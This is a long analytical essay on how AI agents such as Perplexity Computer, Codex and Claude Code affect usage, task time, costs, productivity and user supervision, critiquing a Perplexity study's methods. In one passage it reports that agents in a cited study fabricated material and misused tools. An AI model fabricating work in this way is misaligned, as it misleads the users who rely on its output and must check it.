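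Few workplaces are as favourable to agents as OpenAI. Its staff know the models well and have no usage limits, and the company ran training sessions during the spring, when the other departments switched. Johnston and colleagues present OpenAI's usage as an indication of what may happen elsewhere once obstacles such as unfamiliarity and usage limits are removed, and they warn that it isn't typical today.

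Even among legal staff, ChatGPT's falling share of tokens doesn't prove that people chatted less. The median member of the legal staff generated 13 times as many tokens across both products in June 2026 as in November 2025. Suppose a lawyer went from 1,000 tokens, all in ChatGPT, to 13,000, with 85% in Codex. That would leave 1,950 tokens in ChatGPT, nearly twice as many as before. ChatGPT's output would have fallen only if Codex's share had passed about 92%.

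Engineers probably did cut back on ChatGPT. Their median output rose 27-fold, and the average engineer now generates 99% of it in Codex. An engineer who generated 1,000 tokens in November, split evenly between the two products, would now generate 27,000, with 270 of them in ChatGPT, down from 500. Both examples mix medians with averages, so they show what is possible rather than what any one person did.

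Perplexity's data suggests the opposite. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* reports that Computer's cumulative queries after 90 days were 84 times their first-week total. With constant use, the total would have been about 13 times the first week's, since 90 days is nearly 13 weeks, so Computer's average week was about 6.5 times as busy as its first. Over the same period, Search queries reached 14 times their first-week total among people who used Computer, a slight rise in use, and 12 times among those who didn't, a slight fall.

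Computer users may have been more active to begin with, so the researchers matched 61,913 of them with a similar number of people who never used it. Each match had the same subscription plan and main search topic, and a similar number of earlier searches. The researchers then used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. For user i on day t, they fitted

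searchesᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β × afterᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here αᵢ is the user's usual level of searching, γₜ is the effect of anything that affects everyone on that day, such as a weekend, and εᵢₜ is the remaining variation. afterᵢₜ is 1 from the day of a person's first Computer query and 0 before it, and always 0 for people who never used Computer. β is the number of extra searches a day associated with adopting Computer.

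The estimate was 1.05, and the estimates for all 20 search topics were positive. Two other ways of handling the different starting dates gave 1.10 and 1.12. The estimate compares the change in adopters' daily searches with the change in their matches' searches, so adopters' own searches may have risen by less than 1.05. For example, the estimate would be the same if adopters went from 4.0 searches a day to 4.5 while their matches fell from 4.0 to 3.45.

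The comparison could overstate Computer's effect if use fell among the people matched to adopters. Every adopter was still using Perplexity on the day they first tried Computer, but some of their matches may have stopped by then. The estimates fit this explanation, rising from 0.94 for people who adopted before March 25 to 1.28 for those who adopted after April 18, though improvements to Computer could have had the same effect. People may also have tried Computer when a new project had them searching more anyway.

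Among adopters, each additional Computer query on a given day was associated with only 0.019 more searches, or one for every 53 Computer queries. That number should be larger if people regularly returned to Search with new questions raised by Computer's work. The extra daily search seems to be associated with becoming a Computer user rather than with how much someone uses it. Still, Computer could have reduced searching overall only if these biases accounted for more than one search a day, so a large shift away from Search looks unlikely.

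The OpenAI and Perplexity results are compatible because one measures shares of tokens and the other counts queries. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 10 questions a day and gets a 500-token reply to each. After adopting an agent, they ask the chatbot 11 questions a day and also give the agent one daily job that generates 200,000 tokens. They now ask the chatbot 10% more questions, but its share of their tokens has fallen from 100% to under 3%.

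People can also replace chat with an agent for some jobs and use chat more for others. A person who once researched a report through 20 searches may hand the whole job to Computer and use the time saved to ask chat quick questions that aren't worth delegating. Perplexity's credit system encourages this by charging only for the large jobs. OpenAI's staff have no such reason to save Codex for large jobs, and can also ask it quick questions.

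Perplexity can't see what its users do elsewhere, so the extra daily search may have replaced one on Google or a question to ChatGPT. If so, Computer would have moved questions to Perplexity from other services without increasing the total number people asked.

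## The same request sent to a chatbot and to an agent

People give agents bigger jobs than they give chatbots, so the average agent session would run longer even if both products worked identically. For example, two products might each need 10 seconds for a quick look-up and 10 minutes for a report. If nine in ten requests to the first are look-ups and nine in ten requests to the second are reports, their average times are 69 seconds and 541 seconds. The second average is about eight times the first entirely because people asked for more reports.

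To separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the task, researchers need to compare the same task in both products. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* does this with matched pairs of sessions, one in Perplexity Search and one in Computer, that the same person opened with nearly the same words. The users sent these repeated requests without being asked, during Computer's first three months.

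### Finding the pairs

The researchers sampled 100,000 people who had started at least one session in both Computer and Search between February 27 and May 27, 2026. From Computer, they took every session in which the agent used an execution tool, such as one that runs code or creates a file. From Search, they took each person's most recent sessions, up to 100. They compared only the opening queries.

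They turned each query into an embedding, the list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and measured how closely each person's Computer queries resembled the same person's Search queries. The measure was cosine similarity, which for two embeddings u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. Two embeddings that point in the same direction score 1. The researchers kept only pairs above 0.99, an angle of about 8 degrees or less, to allow for differences in punctuation and line breaks but little else.

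Each query could belong to only one pair. The matching was "greedy", meaning the program took the best available match each time and never revisited earlier matches to improve the overall pairing. This hardly matters when every accepted match is almost word for word. The researchers then drew 10,000 of these pairs at random, which came from 8,357 people. The most common subjects were business, technology and finance.

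It helps to compare requests from the same person to the chatbot and the agent, because the amount of work an agent does depends on who is asking. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and one from an expert to about 12. Comparing experts on one product with novices on the other would therefore confuse differences between the users with differences between the products.

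The design controls less well for differences in the task. The description suggests that the embedding covers only the typed words. If so, two requests to "summarise this" would match perfectly even with different files attached, and so would "What moved the markets today?" asked in March and again in May, even though the answers would differ.

### Minutes against seconds

| Per matched session | Search | Computer | Ratio |
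|---|---|---|---|
| Mean machine time | 33 seconds | 26 minutes | 48 |
| Median machine time | 14 seconds | 9 minutes | 40 |
| Mean number of queries | 2.8 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Sessions that used a connector | 1.8% | 7.9% | 4.4 |
| Mean connector calls | 0.10 | 1.19 | 12 |

For Computer, machine time runs from when the user submits a message to the end of the model's last response in that turn, added up over the session. For Search, it runs from when the server receives each query to when it sends the last token. Neither measure includes the time people spend reading and thinking between turns.

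The 48-fold gap is partly because people sent Computer nearly twice as many queries per session. Per query, the gap is about 25-fold, or roughly 5 minutes compared with 12 seconds.

A few very long sessions also raise Computer's mean. The researchers capped session length at three hours, and fewer than 5% of sessions exceeded that limit. Those sessions could account for up to 9 minutes of the 26-minute mean (5% of 180). The median of 9 minutes is therefore a better guide to a typical Computer session, and it is still about 40 times the median for Search.

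The measured time may also include time Computer spent waiting for its user. The agent paused at least once for an approval, an answer or a file in 38% of its sessions, and the researchers don't say whether they subtracted the wait. If they didn't, an approval request left unanswered for an hour added an hour of "machine time". The total may also be too low, because Computer can work on several parts of a job at once. Four subordinate agents working side by side for 10 minutes add 10 minutes to the total rather than 40.

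The ratio ranged from 75 for local information and 64 for finance down to 27 for education and 26 for science. The researchers suggest that Search already handles much of what people want in the last two subjects, such as having a concept explained.

Connectors account for little of the extra time in most sessions, since more than 90% of Computer sessions didn't use one. The main exception was finance, where 23% of Computer sessions used a connector, compared with 1.2% of Search sessions.

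Search and Computer didn't reliably use the same applications for the same opening request. At least one session used a connector in 914 pairs, and in 735 of those only Computer did. Based on the published percentages, both used one in about 55 pairs, and only Search did in about 125. So in roughly 70% of the pairs where Search used a connector, Computer did not. Perhaps Computer found the information another way, or the person had connected different accounts by then.

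### What people wrote next

If an agent takes over the steps of a job, its user should have less to direct and more to check. To test this, the researchers took 1,000 pairs in which both sessions had at least two turns and used a model to sort all 15,507 follow-up messages into ten categories. In a "drill-down", the user asks about the existing output ("why did you choose this?"), while in an "extension", the user asks for a new part that builds on it ("now add a chart").

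| Follow-up message | Search | Computer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill-down | 23.4% | 22.0% | −1.4 |
| New subtask | 17.0% | 16.5% | −0.5 |
| Extension | 12.5% | 14.2% | +1.7 |
| Revision | 13.9% | 14.1% | +0.2 |
| Verification | 9.7% | 10.5% | +0.8 |
| Data input | 8.4% | 8.5% | +0.1 |
| Confirmation | 6.8% | 6.5% | −0.3 |
| Format or delivery | 3.4% | 2.7% | −0.7 |
| Retry | 1.4% | 0.7% | −0.7 |
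| Unclassified | 3.5% | 4.3% | +0.8 |

The two mixes of message categories are almost the same. Moving 3.6% of the messages in one mix to other categories would make them identical, and the model left about the same share of messages unclassified.

The researchers nevertheless conclude that Computer shifts follow-ups toward "higher-order work such as verification and extension", and that the user's role changes from operator to supervisor. The differences point that way, but they are too small to support so broad a conclusion. Chance could produce a 0.8-point rise in verification in samples of this size. The 1.7-point rise in extensions would be harder to attribute to chance if the messages were independent, but they came from only 1,000 sessions on each side, and one person adding chapter after chapter to a document could contribute dozens of extensions.

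Message counts per session, unlike shares, show that people checked and extended the agent's work more often without directing it any less. They sent an average of 7.1 follow-ups to Search and 8.4 to Computer. Extensions rose from 0.89 per session with Search to 1.20 with Computer, and verification rose from 0.69 to 0.88, which fits the idea of the user as a supervisor. But confirmations and data inputs also rose slightly, and only retries and requests about format or delivery fell.

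These pairs can't show whether agents reduce steering in general, because the sample excludes some of the most relevant cases, such as those where Computer finished a job in one turn but the same person needed six turns with Search. The remaining sessions are also unusually long, with about 8 queries in Search and 9 in Computer, compared with 2.8 and 5.3 across all the pairs.

### Fewer complaints

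The researchers also rated the user's dissatisfaction with each response as zero, low, mid or high, based on what the user did next. Asking again, correcting the system or reporting an error counted as signs of dissatisfaction. The rating was mid or high for 2.9% of Search responses and 1.3% of Computer responses, a reduction of 55%. With low ratings included, the rates were 16.6% and 10.8%, a reduction of 35%.

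Computer keeps this advantage per session, even though its sessions are longer. At the follow-up counts above, there would be about 0.21 seriously dissatisfied messages per Search session and 0.11 per Computer session. People also retried about half as often with Computer, which is consistent with this, although they asked for revisions about equally often with both.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that the work was good. The marketing news site PPC Land points out that a user who accepts a polished but flawed document counts as satisfied. A user who gives up and closes the window sends no next message, so the measure misses that failure too. Both gaps may inflate measured satisfaction more for agents than for chatbots, because a wrong formula deep in a workbook is harder to notice than a wrong sentence in a short answer.

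Direct checks of agents' work have been less favorable. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents were much faster than human workers but produced lower-quality work, partly because they fabricated material and misused tools. According to PPC Land, the study came from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford and compared 48 workers with four agent frameworks on 16 tasks. The agents are now a year old and were compared with people rather than a chatbot, so an agent could still produce better work than Search. But the evaluators examined the work itself for faults, including some that a busy user might have missed.

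### Why send the same words twice?

The researchers call their pairs "natural experiments", a term for situations in which circumstances approximate random assignment. But here the users chose where to send each request and when to resend it, and their reasons could affect the results.

The most worrying possibility is that many people pasted a request into Computer because Search had answered it poorly. The pairs would then include an unusually large number of Search failures. Other people may have been trying out a new product, repeating a weekly request, or correcting a wrong choice of mode. Some may have gone from Computer to Search to check a claim or save credits. The researchers don't report which session came first or how much time passed between them.

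A small number of failed searches could produce the gap in dissatisfaction. Suppose Search and Computer would each normally draw mid or high dissatisfaction on 1.3% of responses. Suppose also that a seventh of the pairs exist because Search failed, and that 12.5% of the Search responses in those pairs drew mid or high dissatisfaction. Search's overall rate would then be 2.9%, the published figure, even with no difference in the products' ordinary quality.

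The order could also affect the follow-up messages. Someone who has already read Search's answer has fewer basic questions to ask Computer, which might explain the slightly lower share of drill-downs. Perplexity has the timestamps, so it could check both results by looking only at pairs in which Computer came first.

This problem affects machine time much less. Search takes about as long to give a bad answer as a good one, and the order of the sessions can't plausibly explain the difference between 14 seconds and 9 minutes.

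### Only the sessions where the agent acted

As in the study's comparison of what people ask for, the execution-tool rule applies only to Computer, and it depends on what the agent did after receiving the request. If someone asked both products to explain compound interest and Computer simply replied, the pair was dropped. The researchers argue that such sessions work much like Search. Dropping them is reasonable for measuring how much Computer does when it carries out a task, but a person deciding where to send a request also needs to know how often Computer will just answer.

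Suppose 40% of the Computer sessions that would otherwise have matched were excluded because they used no execution tool, and that they were as short as Search sessions. Including them would lower Computer's mean from 26 minutes to about 16, and the ratio of Computer's mean to Search's from 48 to 29. The share of Computer sessions with a connector would fall from 7.9% to 4.7%, since a connector call counts as using an execution tool and so none of the excluded sessions had one. Computer would still be far ahead of Search on both measures.

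The comparison includes only agent requests with a close match in Search. This excludes requests like "Send this to everyone on the project", which few people would have typed into a search box. In a summary of *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, its lead author, Jeremy Yang, describes the estimates as "local to that subset". Yang expects even larger gains on the excluded requests because they tend to be more complex. Yang may be right, but complex jobs also give an agent more chances to fail, and the matched pairs provide no evidence about the excluded requests.

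### Is a long run useful work?

The researchers describe machine time as work the agent performs for its user, but it also includes time spent waiting for slow websites, repeating failed steps and doing things nobody needed. An agent that found the same answer in half the time would score lower on this measure. Machine time can also change with the model's speed, even when the work is the same. Anthropic notes that one of its models has a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly, so the same text takes 40% of the time.

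Agents can also run for a long time and fail, so running times alone wouldn't distinguish successes from failures. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

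Three of the four researchers work for Perplexity, which has an interest in how people read these numbers, and the fourth is at Harvard. PPC Land notes that the study compares only Perplexity's own products, a newer paid agent and an older free assistant. A chatbot that runs code within an ordinary conversation might well have narrowed the gap.

That interest matters most where the researchers had to make choices, such as which sessions to drop, what counts as dissatisfaction and how to summarise a table. It matters less for recorded times, which leave less room for judgement. Readers can check the summary of the follow-up results because the researchers published the full table, which shows less than the summary suggests. They can't rerun the matching with another threshold or sort the pairs by date, because the logs are private.

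### How long other agents run

Studies of other agents measure running time in different ways, which makes the figures look further apart than they are.

| Product and users | What the figure covers | Median | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, matched sessions, spring 2026 | One session | 9 minutes | Under 5% exceed 3 hours |
| Claude Code, interactive use, early 2026 | One turn | About 45 seconds | 99.9th percentile: over 45 minutes |
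| Codex, OpenAI staff, June 2026 | All of a person's turns in a day, added together | 2.5 hours | 99th percentile: about 71 hours |

Most Claude Code turns are short. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, while the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, then fell slightly. To explain the decline, Anthropic suggests that new users may have changed the mix, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

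The rise was steady, even when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the rise came partly from users learning to trust the tool with larger jobs, not only from better models. Turn length is an imperfect measure of that trust, because a better model may finish the same job sooner and subagents can shorten a turn by sharing the work.

Newer data on Claude Code is measured in actions instead of minutes. Between October 2025 and April 2026, a typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. The number depended partly on how much the user delegated. Anthropic found that Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made most of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do. These figures exclude automated runs with no person in the conversation,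 which may well be the longest.

Codex's 71 hours in a day are possible because people run several agents at once. Three agents working around the clock would total 72 hours. Johnston and colleagues add up the time that each agent is active, including gaps of up to 30 minutes between responses. They exclude longer gaps, when the agent is often waiting for its user, but a 20-minute wait for the user's answer could still count as running time.

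Running agents in parallel was normal at OpenAI in June 2026 and much less common elsewhere. Johnston and colleagues measured the largest number of agents each person ran at once during one week, ignoring overlaps of 30 seconds or less. About 64% of individual users and 67% of those in organisations never ran two at once, compared with 11% of OpenAI's staff. Nearly 29% of the staff ran five or more. Because this is a weekly peak, someone who ran five agents together for one minute counts the same as someone who did so all week.

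Outside OpenAI, daily Codex running time grew mainly among the heaviest users. Between early April and June, the 99th percentile rose by about 50% for individuals and 25% for people in organisations, while the median person still used Codex only now and then during the day. At OpenAI, the 99th percentile rose by 88%.

The June figures for OpenAI are probably well out of date. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, tracks the value of OpenAI researchers' agent use at the prices outside customers pay. If running time grew at the same rate, three monthly doublings would turn 2.5 hours a day into 20. Running time may have grown more slowly, because switching to a more expensive model raises the value of an hour's use without making any agent run longer.

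## When handing over a task pays

An agent that runs for nine minutes takes little of its user's time if the user does something else meanwhile. But the user has to explain the job first and check the result afterwards, which can take longer than doing a small job by hand. For example, unsubscribing from one shop's emails by hand takes a few clicks, but unsubscribing from sixty might take an hour, and the instruction to the agent would be hardly any longer than for one.

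*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* expresses this trade-off as a simple cost model. A person can do a task of s steps with a chatbot's help or hand it to an agent. Either way, the cost in minutes or dollars is a fixed amount, f, plus an amount for each step, m:

cost with a chatbot = f_chat + m_chat × s

cost with an agent = f_agent + m_agent × s

The fixed cost covers specifying the task and checking the result. The model assumes that this cost is higher with an agent, because the user hands over a whole job at once, but that each step costs less, because the machine carries it out. Setting the two costs equal and solving for s gives the break-even number of steps:

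s* = (f_agent − f_chat) / (m_chat − m_agent)

Below s* the chatbot is cheaper. Above it the agent is cheaper, and its advantage grows with every further step.

### Four steps or twenty-seven

The researchers report that a person spends 2.66 minutes per step with Perplexity Search and 0.46 with Computer, a difference of 2.20. They don't measure the fixed time per task, so the values here are only illustrative. If the fixed time is 1 minute for Search and 10 for Computer, the break-even point s* is 9 / 2.20, or about 4 steps. If careful checking raises Computer's fixed time to 60 minutes, s* is 59 / 2.20, or about 27 steps.

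The study's only direct evidence on the fixed effort of handing over a task is how much people typed. The median Computer session had 652 characters of user messages, compared with 448 for the matched Search session. Typing the extra 204 characters takes about a minute. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves out checking the output, which probably takes more effort.

The per-step figures also don't fit the study's session averages. The average task took an estimated 269 minutes with Search and 36 with Computer. At 2.66 minutes per step, the Search average implies 101 steps per task, while at 0.46 minutes per step, the Computer average implies 78, even though the tasks are the same. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, but the effect on the example is small. The researchers also estimated directly how much the time gap grows with each tool call and got 2.39 minutes. Using that instead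 of 2.20 gives break-even points of about 4 and 25 steps.

The assumption that checking takes a fixed amount of time matters more. Checking a spreadsheet row by row takes longer when there are more rows. If checking adds a minute per step to the fixed 10 minutes, the break-even point rises from 4 steps to 7.5. If it adds more than 2.2 minutes per step, using the agent never saves time, however long the task.

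### Where the 269 minutes come from

The researchers didn't time anyone doing these tasks by hand. They took the 10,000 matched pairs of sessions and estimated, from Computer's log, how long a person with only Search would need to do the rest of the work. Each call to an execution tool added a set number of minutes:

| What the agent did | Minutes charged to a person |
|---|---|
| Wrote a new file, or wrote and ran a piece of code | 15 |
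| Edited a file, or completed a browser job of several steps | 10 |
| Ran a command, used a connected service, put a site online or started a server | 5 |
| Located a file or phrase, or inspected a system | 3 |
| Exported and delivered a file | 2 |
| Clicked or typed in a web application | 0.5 |
| Searched or read | 0 |

Suppose an agent runs four commands, writes two pieces of code, creates a report, edits it three times and delivers it. A person would need 97 minutes for the same work, according to the schedule. The average across the sample was 269 minutes, with a high of 596 for programming.

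For Computer, the researchers added a flat 10 minutes of human oversight to the average machine time of 26 minutes, for a total of 36 minutes and a time saving of 87%. To estimate costs, they used average US wages for each field, from $25 to $67 an hour, and added the cost of running the model, $4 to $10 per task for Computer and $0.05 for Search. They estimated a cost saving of 94%.

The saving in cost is larger probably because the cost estimate includes the 10 minutes of oversight but not the 26 minutes of waiting. The researchers attribute it to differences in wages between fields, but the same wage applies to both products. At $45 an hour, with $5 for the model, a task would cost about $202 with Search and $12.50 with Computer, a saving of 94%. Including the wait would raise Computer's cost to $32 and reduce the saving to 84%. Leaving it out is reasonable for people who do other work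 while they wait, as several users told the researchers they did.

The model's cost matters most for small jobs. At $45 an hour, $4 to $10 in model costs would pay for about 5 to 13 minutes of a person's time, so an agent that saves only a few minutes can cost more than those minutes are worth.

### A second estimate and 25 interviews

As a check, the researchers gave a language model the text of each request and asked how long a skilled professional who had Search's answers would need to do the rest of the work. The model's estimates averaged 227 minutes, which implies a time saving of 84%. They don't depend on the schedule of minutes, because the model didn't see Computer's tool calls.

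The two averages are close, but the estimates for particular fields differ more. Programming had the largest speed-up of any named field by the tool-based method, at 12 times, but one of the smallest by the language model's estimate, at 5.4 times. The model's figure implies that the average programming task would take a person about 260 minutes, less than half the 596 minutes from the schedule. The model's estimates are also guesses that nobody compared with measured times.

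The researchers also interviewed 25 active Computer users about jobs they had completed. Those who could give figures reported speed-ups of 5 to more than 300 times, with a median of about 25. One said that synthesising 1,000 pages took 15 minutes instead of two weeks. Nobody can read 1,000 pages in 15 minutes, so this user must have relied on the agent's reading of most of them. People who found Computer disappointing were also less likely to still be active users, and so less likely to be interviewed.

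People can misjudge their own speed even on work they know well. In a randomised trial described in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026), experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought they had been faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and are far behind today's, so the slowdown may well have disappeared, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to prefer measured times to remembered ones.

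### Changing one assumption at a time

The researchers tested how wrong their assumptions would have to be to remove Computer's advantage. To match Computer's cost, a person with Search would have to finish all the manual steps in 14 to 24 minutes, depending on the field. The average time saving would disappear if the schedule overstated human time about sevenfold, or if oversight took about 240 minutes instead of 10. The cost saving would remain even with a 16-fold overstatement or 260 minutes of oversight.

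Each test changes only one assumption, and moderate errors in both would reduce the estimated saving far more. If the schedule is three times too generous and oversight takes an hour, the task would take 90 minutes with Search and 86 with Computer, a saving of only four minutes. In a summary of *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang calls the results "approximate orders of magnitude", which describes them better than a precise 87%.

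### Would a person take the same steps?

The schedule assumes that a person would repeat every execution step the agent took. But to find the three largest orders in a spreadsheet, a person could sort the column in seconds, while an agent might write a short program, which the schedule counts as 15 minutes of the person's time. The schedule also counts repeated attempts, so a command that the agent runs five times before it works adds 25 minutes to the person's estimated time.

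*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* compared how people and agents did the same tasks. At a broad level, 83% of their steps matched, nearly always in the same order. At a finer level, the match was 34.9% with people who used programming tools and 7.1% with people who didn't. Agents wrote programs for almost everything, including design work that people did by eye.

The schedule can also undercount human work. A program that corrects 10,000 rows of data counts as one call, or 15 minutes, but making the corrections by hand could take days. Overcounts and undercounts may partly cancel out in the average, but not for a particular task.

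The same study timed people directly, and agents took 88.3% less time on tasks that both completed successfully. This makes Perplexity's 87% figure more plausible as an estimate of the time agents save in carrying out work, but the study's comparison excludes failed tasks and any time a person would spend checking the agent's output.

The schedule also makes it hard to test the cost model with this data. Every execution call adds assumed minutes to the Search side, so the time gap would almost have to grow on longer tasks. The researchers present this growth as evidence that agents save more on those tasks. They report that the gap also grows when they use the language model's estimates, which is better evidence.

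### When the agent fails

The estimate of 36 minutes assumes that the agent succeeds. If it succeeds with probability p, and the user otherwise has to do the whole job with the chatbot, the expected cost with an agent becomes

f_agent + m_agent × s + (1 − p) × (f_chat + m_chat × s)

and the break-even point becomes

s* = (f_agent − p × f_chat) / (p × m_chat − m_agent)

OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. At that rate, using the earlier per-step figures, the break-even point rises from 4 steps to about 12 with a fixed overhead of 10 minutes, and from 27 to 78 with one of 60 minutes. If the success rate is below about 17%, handing over the task never saves time.

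The risk of failure can also make long tasks not worth delegating. If each step had a 1% chance of ruining the job, a 10-step task would succeed about 90% of the time and a 100-step task about 37%. With the fixed 10-minute overhead, the agent would save the most time at around 65 steps, and beyond about 160, delegating would take more time than it saved. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the limit may be much higher, but the time saved won't necessarily keep growing with task length as it does in the original model.

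*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, estimates how much time AI saves once checking and redoing failed work are counted. The tasks analysed took experts an average of 404 minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast. But experts took an average of 109 minutes to review a piece of work, and they preferred GPT-5's version to the human one only 39% of the time. If a person redoes the other tasks from scratch, the average task takes about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI.

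That calculation understates GPT-5's usefulness, since the most common verdict on its losing work was that it was acceptable but weaker than the human version. Current models are also much better, but reviewing their work still takes time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that review alone would limit the speed-up in this workflow to 3.6 times, even if every piece of work were good enough to use.

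Perplexity's flat 10 minutes is much shorter than the review time in GDPval, which was 27% of the time the task took. For a 269-minute task, the same proportion would be 73 minutes. Combining the two levels of oversight with three success rates gives the following illustrative totals, where a failed task costs the full 269 minutes on top:

| Agent's success rate | 10 minutes of oversight | 73 minutes of oversight |
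|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 minutes (87% saved) | 99 minutes (63% saved) |
| 80% | 90 minutes (67% saved) | 153 minutes (43% saved) |
| 46% | 181 minutes (33% saved) | 244 minutes (9% saved) |

Computer still saves time in every case, but the amount depends heavily on two numbers that Perplexity didn't measure. A user who finds a fault can often fix it without starting again, so the lower rows may underestimate the time saved.

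People can also save time by not checking the work, but then some errors reach whoever uses it. Lijo therefore recommends dividing the minutes saved per task by the number of extra errors per task, which gives the time per error at which the saving disappears. If Computer saved 233 minutes per task but let through 20 more errors per 100 tasks, it would save time overall only if the average error took less than 1,165 minutes, or about 19 hours, to put right. Correcting a wrong colour on a slide would take far less time than that, but dealing with a wrong figure in a contract could take far more.

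There is little direct evidence on how long people take when they hand over whole tasks. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* found that people who used AI for particular steps were 24.3% faster than those who worked without it, while people who had it do the entire task were 17.7% slower, partly because they spent time checking and debugging. However, the study's percentages imply that the slowdown figure comes from only about three recorded workflows, and the people in that group tended to have less expertise.

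### From saved hours to finished work

Saving time on one task may add little to a person's or company's final output, because the other tasks still take as long as before. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this for more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

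Developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to the code) with autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent, those that work alongside the developer and those that work alone. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that users install). The gap between coding activity and releases was wider for agents that work alongside developers, which raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

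Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak-link" model, in which AI speeds up writing code but people still have to review it and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights on the two, a single stage of production would look like this, where A is the amount of code and H is human effort:

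output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code (A) and human review (H) both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten raises output by 26%, and adding even more code barely raises it further unless people also review more. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any weights would give a similar limit.

Some of the gap between code and releases may also arise because agents write longer code than people do or save their changes more often, so 180% more commits needn't mean developers did 180% more work. Each release can also contain more improvements than it used to. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that code counts exaggerate productivity than that most of the time saved was wasted, and a 30% rise in releases is still a substantial gain.

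More software doesn't necessarily mean more software use, either. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications rose overall across four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new applications in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The new applications may be worse, or people may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own staff, where agents may help most.

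More recent data from the software company JetBrains also shows a weak link between agent use and code output. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers there for five weeks in the summer of 2026. Engineers made only about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens. But commits leave out a lot of what the agents did. Technical staff evaluated coding agents in a company survey, and in 89% of those evaluations they had used the agent that week for something besides writing code, such as research or planning.

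Gains can also depend on practice. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a small industrial trial with robotics engineers in which only one task, involving highly repetitive code, went as well or better with an agent on both test days. The gap in code quality narrowed between the first day and the second, which suggests that part of an agent's fixed overhead is the time spent learning to use it.

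Handing over a task may save one person time partly by adding to a colleague's work. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described individuals who looked faster while creating review and maintenance work for others. Scientific American reports similar complaints from some open-source projects, where low-quality AI submissions take up the core developers' time. A study that times only the person who sends the request would count this shifted work as time saved.

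Saving time can also be worthwhile when it doesn't lead to more work. Johnston and colleagues describe a field experiment in which workers with an AI tool for email, meetings and writing saved time, especially on email, but did about the same amount and kind of work. If people used the time to rest or go home earlier, that benefit wouldn't show up in output statistics. One practitioner in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* called this the "swimming-pool metric", after employees who had more time to spend in the company pool.

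## Supervision of agents and the risk of what they do

When a chatbot drafts an email, the user reads it and can catch mistakes before sending it. An agent connected to the mailbox can send the email itself. The user can still check the agent's work, but has to decide whether to do so before each action, during the run, or after the agent finishes.

Each way of supervising an agent has a drawback. Approving every action lets the user catch a wrong address before an email goes out, but unsubscribing from sixty shops' emails could mean answering sixty prompts. Watching the agent and stopping it when it goes wrong only works if the user is at the screen and reacts quickly enough. Inspecting the result takes no attention during the run and works well for a document nobody has used yet, but it comes too late for an email the agent has already sent.

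Users can also set limits before the agent starts. In Claude's apps, they can let Claude read a calendar but require approval before it sends someone an invitation, according to Anthropic. In Claude Code's plan mode, the user reviews a list of intended steps instead of approving them one at a time. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. These developers set limits in advance, planned jobs with the agent, monitored runs and reviewed results. Usage logs record approvals and interruptions, but they can't show how carefully someone read a plan or a finished file.

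### Who stops the agent

In the matched Perplexity sessions, Computer paused for its user in 38% of sessions and Search in 0.8%. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* reports that Computer asked for approval in 24.2% of sessions, asked an open question in 16.9%, requested structured input in 2.3% and waited for a file in 0.7%. These add up to 44%, more than the 38% that paused, so some sessions paused for more than one reason. Computer paused in 13% of queries and Search in 0.3%. The average Computer session had 5.3 queries, so sessions with any pause had an average of about 1.8 queries with one.

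Some of the gap was inevitable, because Search has little for a user to approve and the researchers kept only the Computer sessions that used an execution tool, which are the ones most likely to need approval. The clarifying questions are more informative, because they were possible in Search too but hardly ever appeared there.

Users pressed stop in a similar share of sessions, 3.7% for Computer and 3.4% for Search. The researchers conclude that people largely trust Computer to finish its tasks. Computer's sessions ran 48 times as long on average, so users pressed stop in one session for about every 12 hours that Computer ran, compared with one for every 16 minutes that Search ran.

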